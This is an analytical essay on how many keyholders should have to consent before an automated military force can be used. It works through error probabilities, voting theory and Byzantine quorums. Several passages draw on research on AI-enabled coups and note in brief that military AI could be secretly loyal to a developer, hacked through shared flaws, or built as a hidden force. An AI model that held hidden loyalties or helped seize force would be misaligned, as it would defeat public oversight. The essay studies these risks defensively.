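# Choosing how many keyholders must agree before automated force can be used

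## What a quorum lock on automated force has to do

Automated force means weapons, drones or police machines that carry out orders with few or no human enforcers who could refuse. Several writers on AI and security have argued that no single person should be able to command such a force. A quorum lock is one way to build that principle into the machinery. It keeps the force inert until enough designated people, the keyholders, consent to its use. The designer must choose the number of keyholders (n) and how many of them must agree (k). If k is too high, a few absent or unwilling keyholders can stop a country from defending itself, and if it is too low, a few keyholders can take the force for themselves.

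The people who run nuclear arsenals have faced the same two dangers for decades. *Nuclear Surety*, a US Department of Defense handbook chapter on keeping the weapons safe and under control, sets the standard that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it and never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", and the political scientist Peter Feaver called it the always/never dilemma. Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near-accidents in the US arsenal, thought nobody could fully meet the requirement. In a passage from his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that the military commands "have been asked to do the impossible". Political leaders wanted forces that could destroy a huge variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, even after a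 catastrophic attack on the United States. They also wanted the same organizations never to have a serious accident or an unauthorized use. Sagan attributes the failures to limits that any organization has, rather than to incompetence. He thinks the commands did better than anyone should have expected, though worse than people knew at the time.

The same codes and signatures determine whether a quorum lock stops a rogue officer and whether it lets a proper order through. Requiring an extra code or a second signature helps stop a rogue officer, but it also adds something that could be missing when a proper order comes. Sending out spare copies of a code reduces that risk but gives a rogue officer more copies to use.

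Engineers have made great progress toward ensuring that nuclear weapons never detonate by accident. US design rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of premature nuclear detonation over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per credible accident, before the weapon receives its enabling signals. Nobody can engineer a general's loyalty to that standard. Against deliberate misuse, the Department of Defense relies on coded locks, personnel screening, and a rule that at least two qualified people be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. A quorum lock is a similar safeguard and, like these measures, depends on people.

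Specialists call the "always" half positive control, the ability to use the weapons when the proper authority orders it, and the "never" half negative control, the prevention of any other use. Positive control can be partly measured. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, US Strategic Command uses the probability that crews receive a valid order and take every step needed to commit the weapon. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, describes the balance between the two by asking what happens when the link to the leadership breaks. A force that leans toward negative control fails safe, meaning it does not launch without a message, while a force that leans toward positive control fails deadly, meaning whoever has the weapons can still fire them. China, on Narang's reading of open sources, withholds the ability to fire from its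 missile units until very late in a war, while British missile submarines carry everything needed for a launch on board.

A plain quorum lock fails safe, since silence has the same effect as refusal. Leaders can make the lock less strict by giving subordinates authority in advance, but this somewhat weakens negative control.

### Counting the people on each side

In a k-of-n quorum, any k of the n keyholders can authorize the use of force, and k is called the threshold. If a defence minister, the speaker of a parliament and a chief justice hold the keys to a fleet of drones under a 2-of-3 quorum, any two of them can release the drones. The speaker and the justice can therefore respond to an attack while the minister is out of contact. A minister who wants to surround parliament with the drones needs either the speaker or the justice to agree.

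Capture, the "never" failure, occurs when at least k keyholders are disloyal, coerced, deceived or impersonated, which is enough to authorize an illegitimate use of force. Blocking, the "always" failure, occurs when fewer than k keyholders consent in time to a valid order in a real emergency. A death or a cut cable can cause blocking even if nobody refuses. Refusing an unlawful order does not count as blocking, because the lock exists to allow such refusals. If b of the n keyholders are missing, authorization fails when n−b is less than k. The smallest such b is n−k+1, and any set of that many keyholders is a blocking group.

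With five keyholders the possibilities are these:

| Quorum | Keyholders needed for capture | Keyholders needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

Each row adds up to six, and in general the sum is n+1. So with n fixed, raising k by one means that capture takes one more person and blocking takes one fewer. Adding keyholders can raise both numbers. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 raises each from two to three, and moving to 4-of-7 raises each to four. But every added keyholder is also another person to bribe or lose touch with, so the headcounts alone do not determine how probable either error is.

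If one keyholder in the 2-of-3 quorum dies, the lock becomes a 2-of-2, and either survivor can block the use of force. If a domestic plotter has bribed one keyholder to consent, the plotter needs only one of the other two to agree. A foreign enemy about to attack would instead want a bribed keyholder to withhold consent.

In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir observed that the right k and n can let a large enough majority act while letting a large enough minority block it. For guarding a cryptographic key he suggested n = 2k−1, so that it takes k keyholders either to act or to block. That is a natural default when theft and loss of the key are about equally bad, but with armed force the two harms may be very far from equal.

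Owners of digital money have experienced both errors on a large scale. In *Paralysis Proofs* (2019), Zhang, Daian and colleagues apply the always/never requirement to nearly all systems for managing keys. They report that more than 980,000 bitcoin have been stolen from exchanges and an estimated 4 million permanently lost because owners lost their keys. These totals do not separate wallets under one key from wallets under a quorum, so they are poor evidence of how well quorums perform, but they are a reason to take the risk of losing access seriously. Zhang and colleagues warn that requiring everyone's consent gives the best protection against stolen keys but lets a single lost key freeze the asset permanently.

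### A lock compared with a promise

Secret sharing is the mathematics that can make a quorum binding. When two keyholders must agree (k = 2), Shamir's method uses a straight line. The secret key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each keyholder gets one other point on the line. Any two of these points fix the line and reveal the key, but a line can run from a single point to any height on the axis, so one keyholder learns nothing about the key. For larger k, the line is replaced by a curve (a polynomial of degree k−1, which takes k points to fix). The arithmetic is done modulo a prime number, so that k−1 pieces leave every possible key equally likely. Padlocks could do the same job, but a cabinet that opens for any six of eleven people needs 462 locks and 252 keys per person. In Shamir's example of a company signing its checks, a device briefly assembles the whole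 key. In the newer threshold schemes for which the US standards institute, NIST (2026), has invited submissions, the parties compute the result jointly while the key stays in pieces. A keyholder who decides to break the rule of a split key must still obtain k−1 other pieces, whereas an ordinary rule depends on officials choosing to keep it. For example, Congress has declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human actions in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

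Secret sharing depends only on how many pieces are combined. A piece that a keyholder gives up at gunpoint works as well as one given freely, so coercion and deception count as capture even when the cryptography is perfect.

### When soldiers could refuse

Armies have long had a rough version of this check. A general who orders troops against a legislature needs officers to pass the order on and soldiers to carry it out, and some may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need for cooperation. Even dictators now depend on other people to fight and administer for them, but machines that fully replace soldiers could answer to one person. Heads of state already have formal authority over the military and could press for machines that follow their orders. In a crisis, a government might deploy such machines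 before anyone had settled how they should respond to an illegal order.

Soldiers' refusal has been an unreliable check in many places. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of them carried out by just a few battalions. Davidson, speaking to Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, uses an explanation from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that the generals are with them. If nobody contradicts them, even units that dislike the coup go along with it. On this account, refusal protects a government only where soldiers expect other soldiers to refuse. That expectation is strong in mature democracies, where military coups are rare, so these countries would lose the most protection by automating their forces.

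The danger is mostly in the future. The Forethought paper ties it to AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that drone warfare had arrived but was not yet fully autonomous. There is already pressure toward full autonomy. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Pentagon pushed Anthropic to drop safeguards that kept its model Claude from powering fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" and ordered Claude out of all military systems.

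The machines themselves could refuse orders, and Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to take no part in coups. But it also sees weaknesses in this safeguard. Commanders may not trust a machine to overrule them on a disputed point of law, and a leader with good AI advice could craft a justification that the machine accepts. Forethought therefore also proposes that orders pass through several officials, or need the approval of several high-ranking ones, with a possible judicial veto. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, similarly worries about too few "fingers on the button" of a drone army, and suggests oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive. Choosing k and n means replacing "several" and "too few" with specific numbers.

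A quorum would replace thousands of possible refusers with a handful of people, and it would not restrain force in the same way. Soldiers' refusal comes in degrees, so if one soldier in ten refuses, the army still has the other nine. Under a 5-of-9 quorum, none of the force is available until the fifth keyholder consents, and then all of it is. Soldiers can also see what an order is doing and stop halfway. Keyholders judge a request from a distance, and their consent covers whatever the force does next unless the lock requires fresh consent later. A plotter who once had to win over battalions, or at least convince them that the matter was settled, would have to win over only five people, whose names are probably public.

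### Ways around the lock

The number of keyholders who must agree matters only if nobody can use the force without going through the lock. Narang notes that permissive action links, the coded switches on nuclear weapons, only delay someone who has the weapon in hand, although modern ones are part of the warhead's design and allow few tries at the code. Some US weapons also automatically destroy their critical components when someone tampers with them. A drone fleet will probably be harder to secure, because it needs regular software updates and spare parts, and the people who supply them need access.

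Forethought describes four routes to a coup with military AI, and a quorum lock directly blocks only the one in which the command structure lets one person give the orders. A developer might still have trained the machines to be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. An attacker might hack them, and if one company's AI designed most of the fleet, a few shared flaws could expose most of it to attack. Or a group might secretly build a separate force with no lock.

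These routes around the lock can reduce the number of people needed to capture the force. Suppose a 5-of-9 quorum guards a drone fleet, but two engineers can together install new control software without asking any keyholder. Those two can capture the fleet. In general, the number needed for capture is the smaller of the quorum size, k, and the size of the smallest group that can get around the lock. Raising k beyond the size of that group adds no protection against capture and still makes blocking easier. An enemy who can jam the keyholders' links, or a technician who can switch off the system that collects their consents, can also block use of the fleet without a blocking group of keyholders. A reviewer who finds two engineers who can bypass the lock should bring their access under the quorum before debating whether k should be five or six.

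## Calculating the threshold from the two errors and their costs

Once nobody can bypass the lock, how often it fails depends on its keyholders. Let p be the chance that a keyholder is reachable and consents in a real emergency, and let c be the chance that a keyholder is captured when somebody tries to seize the force. Each value of p applies to a particular deadline, because more people answer in an hour than in a minute.

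The figures below assume that the keyholders are independent, meaning that one person's absence or disloyalty does not make anyone else's more likely. Officials who share an employer or a bunker are not independent, and both errors are then usually more common than calculated.

With independent keyholders, the number who consent follows the binomial distribution, which also gives the number of heads in a run of coin tosses. The chance that exactly j of n keyholders consent in an emergency is

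C(n, j) × pʲ × (1−p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. To get the chance of blocking, add up these terms for every j below k. To get the chance of capture, put c in place of p and add up the terms for every j from k to n.

This example uses nine keyholders with illustrative values of p = 0.9 and c = 0.1. A 5-of-9 quorum blocks a valid order if at least five keyholders are missing. The chance that five particular people are missing while the other four consent is 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.00066%. There are 126 ways to pick the five, so the chance that exactly five are missing is 0.083%. Cases with six or more missing add another 0.006%. The quorum would therefore block a valid order in about one emergency in 1,100. Capture has the same probability here, because a keyholder is as likely to be missing in an emergency as to go along with a seizure.

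| Quorum | Chance of blocking | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-9 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 4-of-9 | 0.006% | 0.83% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.089% | 0.089% |
| 6-of-9 | 0.83% | 0.006% |
| 7-of-9 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 8-of-9 | 22.5% | 0.00001% |
| 9-of-9 | 61.3% | 0.0000001% |

Unanimity works very badly because a 9-of-9 lock fails in three out of five emergencies, even though each keyholder is 90% reliable. To keep blocking below 1%, every keyholder would have to be reachable and willing about 99.9% of the time. Requiring the last two consents also adds very little protection against capture, since a 7-of-9 quorum already reduces the chance of it to three in a million.

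Voting rules behave similarly. In *The Value of Formalism*, Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013) describe how a proposal is almost certain to pass over a range of low thresholds and almost certain to fail over a range of high ones, with a steep drop in between. In the nine-keyholder example, the chance that the lock opens in an emergency is 99.9% with a threshold of five and 99.2% with six, then falls to 94.7% with seven, 77.5% with eight and 38.7% with nine. Raising the threshold from five to six therefore adds protection against capture while lowering the chance of opening in an emergency by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 17.2 points for going from seven to eight.

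### Adding keyholders

A single keyholder with these probabilities makes each error 10% of the time. The rate is 2.8% for a 2-of-3 quorum, 0.86% for 3-of-5, 0.089% for 5-of-9, and a little over one in a million for 11-of-21. Both errors shrink because the share of keyholders who consent becomes more predictable as the group grows. In an emergency the share is p on average, and its typical deviation from p is √(p(1−p)/n). With p = 0.9, that is 10 percentage points for nine keyholders and 3 for a hundred. The share of captured keyholders likewise varies less around c as n grows. If k/n is held fixed between c and p, the threshold stays the same distance from both averages while the deviations shrink. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance of blocking is at most e^(−2n(p−k/n)²). Doubling n with k/n unchanged squares this limit, so 1% becomes 0.01%.

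If k/n is above p, adding keyholders at the same ratio makes blocking more likely. In the extreme case of unanimity, with p = 0.9, a 3-of-3 lock blocks 27% of valid orders and a 21-of-21 lock blocks 89%. If k/n is below c, adding keyholders at the same ratio makes capture more likely.

The ratio k/n is therefore not enough to describe a lock. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025), which balances theft of an owner's money against the owner's lockout, treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent for simplicity. In this example, however, 4-of-6 blocks 1.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for 2-of-3, and capture falls from 2.8% to 0.13%.

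In practice, p and c will change as n grows. A government that can name five officials it trusts may struggle to name twenty-one, and the later choices may be harder to reach or easier to bribe. The calculation still shows how good an extra keyholder must be to be worth adding.

### Weighing capture against blocking

The two error rates are equal at 5-of-9, but that is the right balance only if the two errors do equal harm. The loss ratio, β, compares them:

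β = (frequency of seizure attempts × loss if one succeeds) ÷ (frequency of real emergencies × loss if the force stays locked)

Suppose a country expects a seizure attempt every 50 years and an emergency every 10 years, and thinks a successful seizure would be 20 times as bad as a blocked defence. Then β is (1/50 × 20) ÷ (1/10 × 1), which is 4. If emergencies become more frequent, β falls, and so does the best threshold.

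The rarity of plots is easy to count twice. If c is the chance that a keyholder is captured during an attempt, β should include the frequency of attempts. If c is instead the chance that a keyholder is captured in a given year, it already includes the chance that nobody tries, so β should not include the frequency of attempts.

A formula from reliability engineering converts β into a threshold. Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, derived it for systems of components, such as relays, that can fail to close or fail to open when they should. Sah and Joseph Stiglitz had described the best threshold in 1988, but k could not be calculated directly from their description. Sah points out that the same mathematics applies to a committee whose members misjudge both good and bad projects. It also applies to keyholders, with consent in place of a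 closed relay.

The formula comes from asking when one more required consent stops being worthwhile. Suppose the threshold is k and the designer considers raising it to k+1. This makes a difference only when exactly k keyholders consent. With fewer than k the force stays locked under either rule, and with more than k it is available under either rule. If exactly k people consent in a real emergency, the stricter lock blocks a valid order. If exactly k captured people consent to a seizure, the stricter lock stops it. So the extra consent is worth requiring as long as

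β × P(exactly k captured) > P(exactly k consent in an emergency)

Both probabilities contain the same C(n, k), which cancels. Write t for p/c and r for (1−p)/(1−c). The condition becomes

β > tᵏ × rⁿ⁻ᵏ

If keyholders are more likely to consent in an emergency than to be captured, t is above 1 and r is below 1. Each step up in k then multiplies the right-hand side by t/r, which is also above 1. Once an extra consent stops being worthwhile, no later one can be worthwhile either. Taking natural logarithms (ln) and solving for the point where the two sides are equal gives

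K = (ln β − n ln r) ÷ ln(t/r)

The best k is K rounded up to a whole number. If K is already a whole number, K and K+1 are equally good.

In the nine-keyholder example, t is 9 and r is 1/9, so K is 4.5 plus ln β divided by 4.39. With β = 1, K is 4.5 and the best threshold is five. With β = 100, K is 5.55, which gives six, and with β = 10,000 it is 6.6, which gives seven. Raising the best threshold k by one requires an 81-fold increase in β. A threshold of six is right for every β above 9 and up to 729, so two people who put β at 10 and at 700 would still choose the same threshold. Unanimity becomes the best choice only when β reaches about 4.8 million.

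Each keyholder's consent multiplies the odds that the emergency is real by t, and each keyholder's silence multiplies them by r. In the example, t is nine and r is one ninth, so five consents and four silences raise the odds ninefold, and six consents and three silences raise them 729-fold. Under the condition, the force should be released when this combined factor is at least β.

Changes in the keyholders can move k as much as very large changes in the stakes:

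| Change from p = 0.9, c = 0.1, β = 1 | K | Best k out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 5 |
| β = 100 | 5.55 | 6 |
| β = 10,000 | 6.60 | 7 |
| c = 0.2 | 5.22 | 6 |
| c = 0.01 | 3.04 | 4 |
| p = 0.6 | 2.80 | 3 |

When p falls to 0.6, only five or six of the nine keyholders consent in a typical emergency, and a 5-of-9 lock blocks 27% of valid orders. A 3-of-9 lock blocks only 2.5%. It has a 5.3% chance of capture, but the lower threshold is still a good trade if the two errors are equally bad. A reviewer with limited time should therefore probably spend more of it checking whether the keyholders can be reached than estimating how bad a coup would be.

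The stakes matter even less in a large group, because ln β does not grow with n. Raising β from 1 to 10,000 moves the threshold from 5 to 7 people in a group of nine keyholders (56% to 78%), and from 50 to 52 people in a group of ninety-nine (51% to 53%).

Shamir's suggestion of n = 2k−1 is exactly right for an odd number of keyholders when β is 1 and a keyholder is as likely to be missing as captured. Under the same conditions, adding a tenth keyholder to a 5-of-9 scheme leaves the total error at about 0.18%, whether the threshold is five or six. Sah proves that whenever two thresholds tie, the designer could drop one member without any loss.

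This calculation does not work if p is below c. That could happen if a president packed the list of keyholders with personal followers who would back a seizure of power more readily than a defence ordered by parliament. Sah shows that the best choice is then either no lock at all or unanimity. Such a country needs different keyholders, because adjusting k cannot fix the problem.

### The costs of deciding and of being overruled

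James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made a similar comparison for voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In chapter 6, "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions" (available on Econlib), they imagine a citizen choosing how many members of a group must agree before it can act. They call the harm the citizen expects from other people's decisions external costs. These costs fall as the required number rises, and reach zero at unanimity, because the citizen can then block anything harmful. But reaching agreement takes time and effort, and these decision-making costs rise with the number required. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

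Being overruled corresponds roughly to capture, and the time and effort of reaching a decision corresponds roughly to blocking. But under unanimity a citizen can veto anything that might hurt him, while most people a drone fleet could hurt hold no key. Requiring all nine keyholders to agree makes capture rare, but a plotter who captures all nine can still harm everyone else. People without keys therefore depend entirely on the keyholders' loyalty.

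Buchanan and Tullock's account of bargaining also suggests that p may depend on the threshold, whereas the binomial model uses the same p at every threshold. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, the eighth chapter of their book (on Econlib), they explain why agreement gets much harder near unanimity. If any five of nine people will do, the others can replace a member who demands a favour in return for agreeing. If all nine must agree, no one can be replaced, so each can hold out for most of the gain. They give the example of towns where a fifth of the neighbouring property owners can object to a change in zoning. Getting the consent of the other four-fifths is much easier than getting everyone's.

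A keyholder under a 9-of-9 rule might also refuse to release the force until the government dropped a prosecution or changed its war aims. The 61% chance of blocking doesn't include such refusals, so the real chance could well be higher. How much higher depends on how much time the emergency leaves to negotiate, which is little during an air raid and plenty during a blockade that lasts for weeks.

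Honest mistakes also matter more at high thresholds. Dougherty and colleagues found cases in which strict voting rules rejected proposals that would have made everybody better off, because one group systematically misjudged them. A few keyholders who wrongly dismiss a real warning can block a necessary defence in the same way, so p must include the chance of misjudgement as well as dead batteries and missed calls.

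Buchanan and Tullock also expect people to want stricter rules for decisions that could do them more damage, such as confiscating property. For a locked force, that means a different β for each use, so reconnaissance flights along a border and armed flights over the capital can have different thresholds.

### Why k must be more than half of n

The calculation so far gives no reason to prefer a simple majority. Buchanan and Tullock saw little reason to prefer 51% of voters to 49%, and thought that anyone who considered a simple majority special should have to show that one of the cost curves has a sharp kink at the midpoint. Dennis Mueller, an economist who studies voting, later gave an argument for such a kink. Dougherty and colleagues illustrate it with 100 voters and a threshold of 40. A tax for street repairs passes with 43 votes, and then a proposal to cancel the repairs passes with 45.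 Whenever the threshold is half of the voters or fewer, separate groups can keep reversing each other's decisions.

With armed force, the result could be much worse than a stalemate. Under a 3-of-9 quorum, three keyholders could order the drones to protect parliament while three others ordered them to clear the building. Both orders would be valid, and the drones would have no way to determine which government's order to follow. If the quorum k is more than half of the n keyholders, any two groups large enough to give orders share at least 2k−n members. With a quorum of five out of nine, they share at least one person, so conflicting orders can both be valid only if someone signs both.

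This rules out the threshold of three that the formula gave for p = 0.6. The expected loss rises steadily on either side of the best k, so the best remaining threshold is the smallest majority, five. But 5-of-9 blocks 27% of valid orders when p is 0.6, and adding people helps only slowly. An 11-of-21 lock would still block about 17%. Raising p to 0.8, perhaps with better phones or a duty roster, helps much more and cuts the share blocked under 5-of-9 to 2%.

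Some decisions can safely require less than a majority. The US Supreme Court agrees to hear a case if four of its nine justices vote to hear it. Dougherty and colleagues point out that the other five cannot reverse that choice, because the four-vote rule applies only to moving from not hearing a case to hearing it.

An example with actual keys comes from the internet, where one master key authenticates the directory that turns website names into addresses. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers from separate outside organizations to activate the device that holds this key. Two separate groups of three could in theory form, but the officers do not decide what the key will sign. According to ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014), they follow a script at a secure site in front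 of auditors and cameras. A low threshold also makes sense because the officers are unpaid volunteers who cover their own travel, which makes them hard to assemble. ICANN, which runs the ceremonies, aims to have four officers at each one so that there is one to spare.

An automated force could likewise use a low threshold for an order that nobody can contradict, such as grounding the whole fleet. If any three of nine keyholders could ground it, no rival group could send the drones elsewhere. But three people could then also stop a defence, whereas under a 5-of-9 lock, five would have to withhold approval to block it.

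### Keyholders who sign both orders

A bare majority prevents contradictory orders only if the keyholders who belong to both majorities are honest. Under 5-of-9, one captured keyholder could sign an order with four colleagues and the opposite order with the other four, even if all eight were loyal and believed they were defending the constitution.

Computer scientists faced this problem with databases copied across several machines, some of which might lie. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, worked out how much the groups must overlap. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for a participant that may misbehave in any way at all.) Let f be the largest number of keyholders who might sign contradictory orders. Two groups of k share at least 2k−n people, and at least one of these must be honest, so 2k−n has to be at least f+1. That gives

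k ≥ (n+f+1) ÷ 2

The same f people might also refuse to sign, so the others must be able to reach the threshold without them. This means k can be at most n−f. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 3f+1.

With nine keyholders, a threshold of six protects against one or two double signers. Two contradictory orders would need twelve signatures, so at least three of the nine people would have to sign both. Protecting against three double signers would take a threshold of seven, but if those three refused to sign, only six people would be left. Adding a tenth keyholder while keeping the threshold at seven solves this. Contradictory orders would then require at least four double signers, and seven people could still sign if three refused.

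These numbers apply when a captured keyholder cannot forge or alter what someone else signed. The requirement is stricter for unsigned information. Suppose a drone has lost its records and must ask the keyholders which order they last approved, with no signed record to check their answers against. Honest members of the overlap must then outnumber the liars, so the overlap must be at least 2f+1 and n at least 4f+1. With two possible liars among nine keyholders, k rises to seven. Requiring signatures lowers k to six, which is worthwhile because blocking rises quickly between six and seven.

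Honest people sometimes need to change their minds, for instance to call off an attack, so orders should carry sequence numbers that let a later recall replace the earlier order instead of contradicting it. Malkhi and Reiter's databases use timestamps for a similar purpose. Each keyholder's device also has to record what it has signed, or a confused official could accidentally become a double signer.

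The designer still has to choose f, and no choice is completely safe. If c is 0.1, three or more of nine keyholders are captured in 5.3% of seizure attempts. The chance of contradictory orders under 6-of-9 is lower, because with exactly three double signers, the six loyal keyholders would also have to split evenly between two opposing orders. That would happen only in a country that is already badly divided.

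### Fear of invasion and fear of a coup

People who fear invasion and people who fear a coup will choose very different values of β. Someone in a small country beside a hostile neighbour may expect an attack requiring the automated force once every ten years and an attempt to seize power once a century. If this person thinks a blocked defence and a seizure would be equally bad, β is 0.1. Someone in a country with peaceful borders and ambitious generals may expect an attack once every 200 years and a seizure attempt once every 20. If this person thinks a seizure would be ten times as bad as a blocked defence, β is 100.

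These two values differ by a factor of a thousand. With p = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the first person's K is 3.98, which gives a threshold of four, and the second person's threshold is six. The majority condition raises the first threshold to five. The two people then disagree only about whether a sixth person must consent, even though their dispute looks like a clash of basic political values.

The case for a low β is that a lost war can be as permanent as a coup, since an occupier may also abolish elections. The case for a high β is that capture may be harder to recover from than a blocked order. Someone who captures an automated force can use it to protect their own position, and there may be no soldiers left to refuse orders, whereas a country whose automated force stays locked might still have an ordinary army and allies. The main question is how much of the country's defence depends on the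 locked machines. If they are a small part, a blocked order does limited damage. As they replace more of the army, a blocked order does more damage, but so does capture, so β might not change much.

History helps only a little in estimating the frequencies. Forethought's count averages over three coups a year worldwide, but one can infer little about any particular country from that average.

The two sides probably disagree about the keyholders as well. A person who fears invasion may imagine jammed radios and ministers killed in the opening strike, and put p at 0.6. A person who fears a coup may imagine threats against ministers' families, and put c at 0.2. These estimates lower the first person's threshold to two and raise the second person's to seven, and most of the gap then comes from p and c. Asking each side for p, c and β separately helps because the government can improve its estimate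 of p with drills, but drills can't show how bad a coup would be.

The best time to settle β is before anyone knows who will hold the keys. Buchanan and Tullock thought people could agree on general rules when they did not know which side they would later be on, but not when one group could predict that it would stay dominant. A party that expects to appoint most of the keyholders for the next twenty years has a reason to prefer a low threshold, whatever its members say about invasion.

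### When nobody can estimate the numbers

Of the three quantities, c is probably the hardest to measure. ICANN's 2014 review reported that none of the 21 people it had originally chosen to look after the internet's master key had been removed for a lack of integrity. But even if each of them had independently had a 13% chance of such a failure, the whole group would still have had a clean record about one time in twenty. Nobody knows how many of them a determined plotter ever approached, or whether ICANN would have noticed.

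Sometimes it is enough to know which error is costlier and which failure is more likely. Sah shows that if blocking is the costlier error (β below 1) and a keyholder is more likely to be missing in an emergency than captured in a plot, the best k is less than n/2+1. With nine keyholders, that means at most five. The majority condition requires at least five, so the answer is five, and nobody has to agree on a probability. If capture is the costlier error and a keyholder is more likely to be captured than missing, the best k is more than n/2. But many people will think capture is costlier and absence more likely. The two rankings then favor different thresholds, so choosing k requires numerical estimates.

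Another approach is to give each quantity a range and look for a threshold whose regret stays low across those ranges. In decision theory, regret is the loss from the choice someone made minus the loss from the choice that would have been best. Suppose reviewers agree only that β is either 1 or 100, and that the keyholders are either good (p = 0.9, c = 0.1) or mediocre (p = 0.8, c = 0.2). The table shows the regret for each threshold, in units of the loss from one blocked defence.

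| Quorum | Good keyholders, β = 1 | Good keyholders, β = 100 | Mediocre keyholders, β = 1 | Mediocre keyholders, β = 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 0 | 0.075 | 0 | 1.685 | 1.685 |
| 6-of-9 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 7-of-9 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |

A threshold of six is best in only one of the four cases, but it has by far the smallest worst-case regret. A threshold of five is best if β is 1, but it does very badly if the keyholders are mediocre and a seizure is a hundred times worse than a blocked defence.

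This result depends on why β is uncertain. The table keeps the loss from blocking fixed and lets capture be up to a hundred times worse. Reviewers might instead agree on how bad capture would be but think that a blocked defence could do only a hundredth of the damage, which also gives β = 100. Every regret in the two β = 100 columns would then be 100 times smaller. The largest regret would be 0.017 for a threshold of five and 0.050 for six, making five the better choice. Reviewers who use worst-case regret should therefore state both losses separately, because the better threshold can depend on the losses themselves and not just on β.

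Worst-case regret also lets whoever proposes the most extreme case strongly influence the threshold. Adding a column with β = 1 million would raise the threshold, however unlikely that value was. A reviewer should ask for a reason before adding a case to the table, and check whether the threshold changes when the most extreme case is removed.

The best available threshold may still not be good enough. Buchanan and Tullock's citizen can decide against collective action if every voting rule would make it too burdensome, and a government can likewise decide to keep human soldiers. With the mediocre keyholders and β = 100, the best quorum is 7-of-9, which blocks 26% of valid orders. The expected loss per emergency, including the chance of capture, is equivalent to 0.29 of a blocked defence. With good keyholders and the same β, a 6-of-9 quorum reduces the expected loss to 0.015.

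## Choosing keyholders so that no group can seize or block the force

The calculations so far assume that the nine keyholders act independently. If four of them work for one company, an attacker who breaks into the company may get four consents at once. Keyholders who act together because they share an employer, patron, location, system or threat form a bloc. If k of n keyholders must agree, a bloc of size b can capture the force on its own when b is at least k, and can block it when b is at least n−k+1. With an odd number of keyholders, requiring a bare majority makes these two limits equal, which maximizes the size of the largest bloc that can do neither. Under a 5-of-9 quorum, a bloc of four can neither release a drone fleet nor keep it locked without help.

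But a plotter who has captured a bloc of four needs only one of the other five keyholders. If each of those five has a 10% chance of being captured (c = 0.1), the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With nine independent keyholders, the chance of capturing the five needed was 0.09%.

That comparison is a little unfair because it assumes the bloc is captured. The last two columns below instead assume that a plotter captures the whole bloc in one attempt out of ten, and that the whole bloc is unreachable in one emergency out of ten. The other five keyholders are independent, with p = 0.9 and c = 0.1.

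| Quorum | Capture, if the plotter has the bloc | Capture overall | Blocking overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 41% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 6-of-9 | 8.1% | 0.81% | 10.0% |
| 7-of-9 | 0.86% | 0.086% | 10.8% |
| 8-of-9 | 0.046% | 0.005% | 17.3% |

Even on this gentler assumption, both errors under 5-of-9 are 46 times as likely as with nine independent people. Raising k to seven cuts the plotter's chance from 41% to 0.9%, but any k above five gives the bloc a veto, because the other five keyholders are too few to meet the threshold alone.

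No threshold fully offsets the effect of a bloc of four. With a loss ratio (β) of 100, the bloc raises the best threshold from six to eight, and even then the expected loss per emergency is 0.18 times the loss from a blocked defence, compared with 0.015 times for nine independent keyholders. A designer who finds such a bloc should therefore try to break it up before reconsidering the threshold, k.

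Smaller blocs can together weaken a quorum too. If three institutions each supply three keyholders who always act together, a 5-of-9 quorum amounts to a 2-of-3 quorum of institutions. Each error then has a probability of 2.8%, the same as with three people.

A designer who cannot break up a bloc can limit how many of its consents count. Suppose the threshold stays at five but the lock accepts at most two consents from the bloc of four. A plotter who has the bloc's support then needs three of the other five keyholders, so the chance of capture is 0.9%, the same as under 7-of-9. But the bloc has no veto, because the other five can release the force without it. The overall chance of blocking is 4.9%, less than half that under 7-of-9. This only works if the designer knows who belongs to the bloc.

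### Who appoints and dismisses the keyholders

Officials who owe their posts to the same person are likely to act as a bloc. If five of nine keyholders must agree, a president who appoints five may control the force alone, and one who appoints four needs only one other keyholder to agree. It is safer if no one appoints more than three. The president, the legislature and the highest court could each name three.

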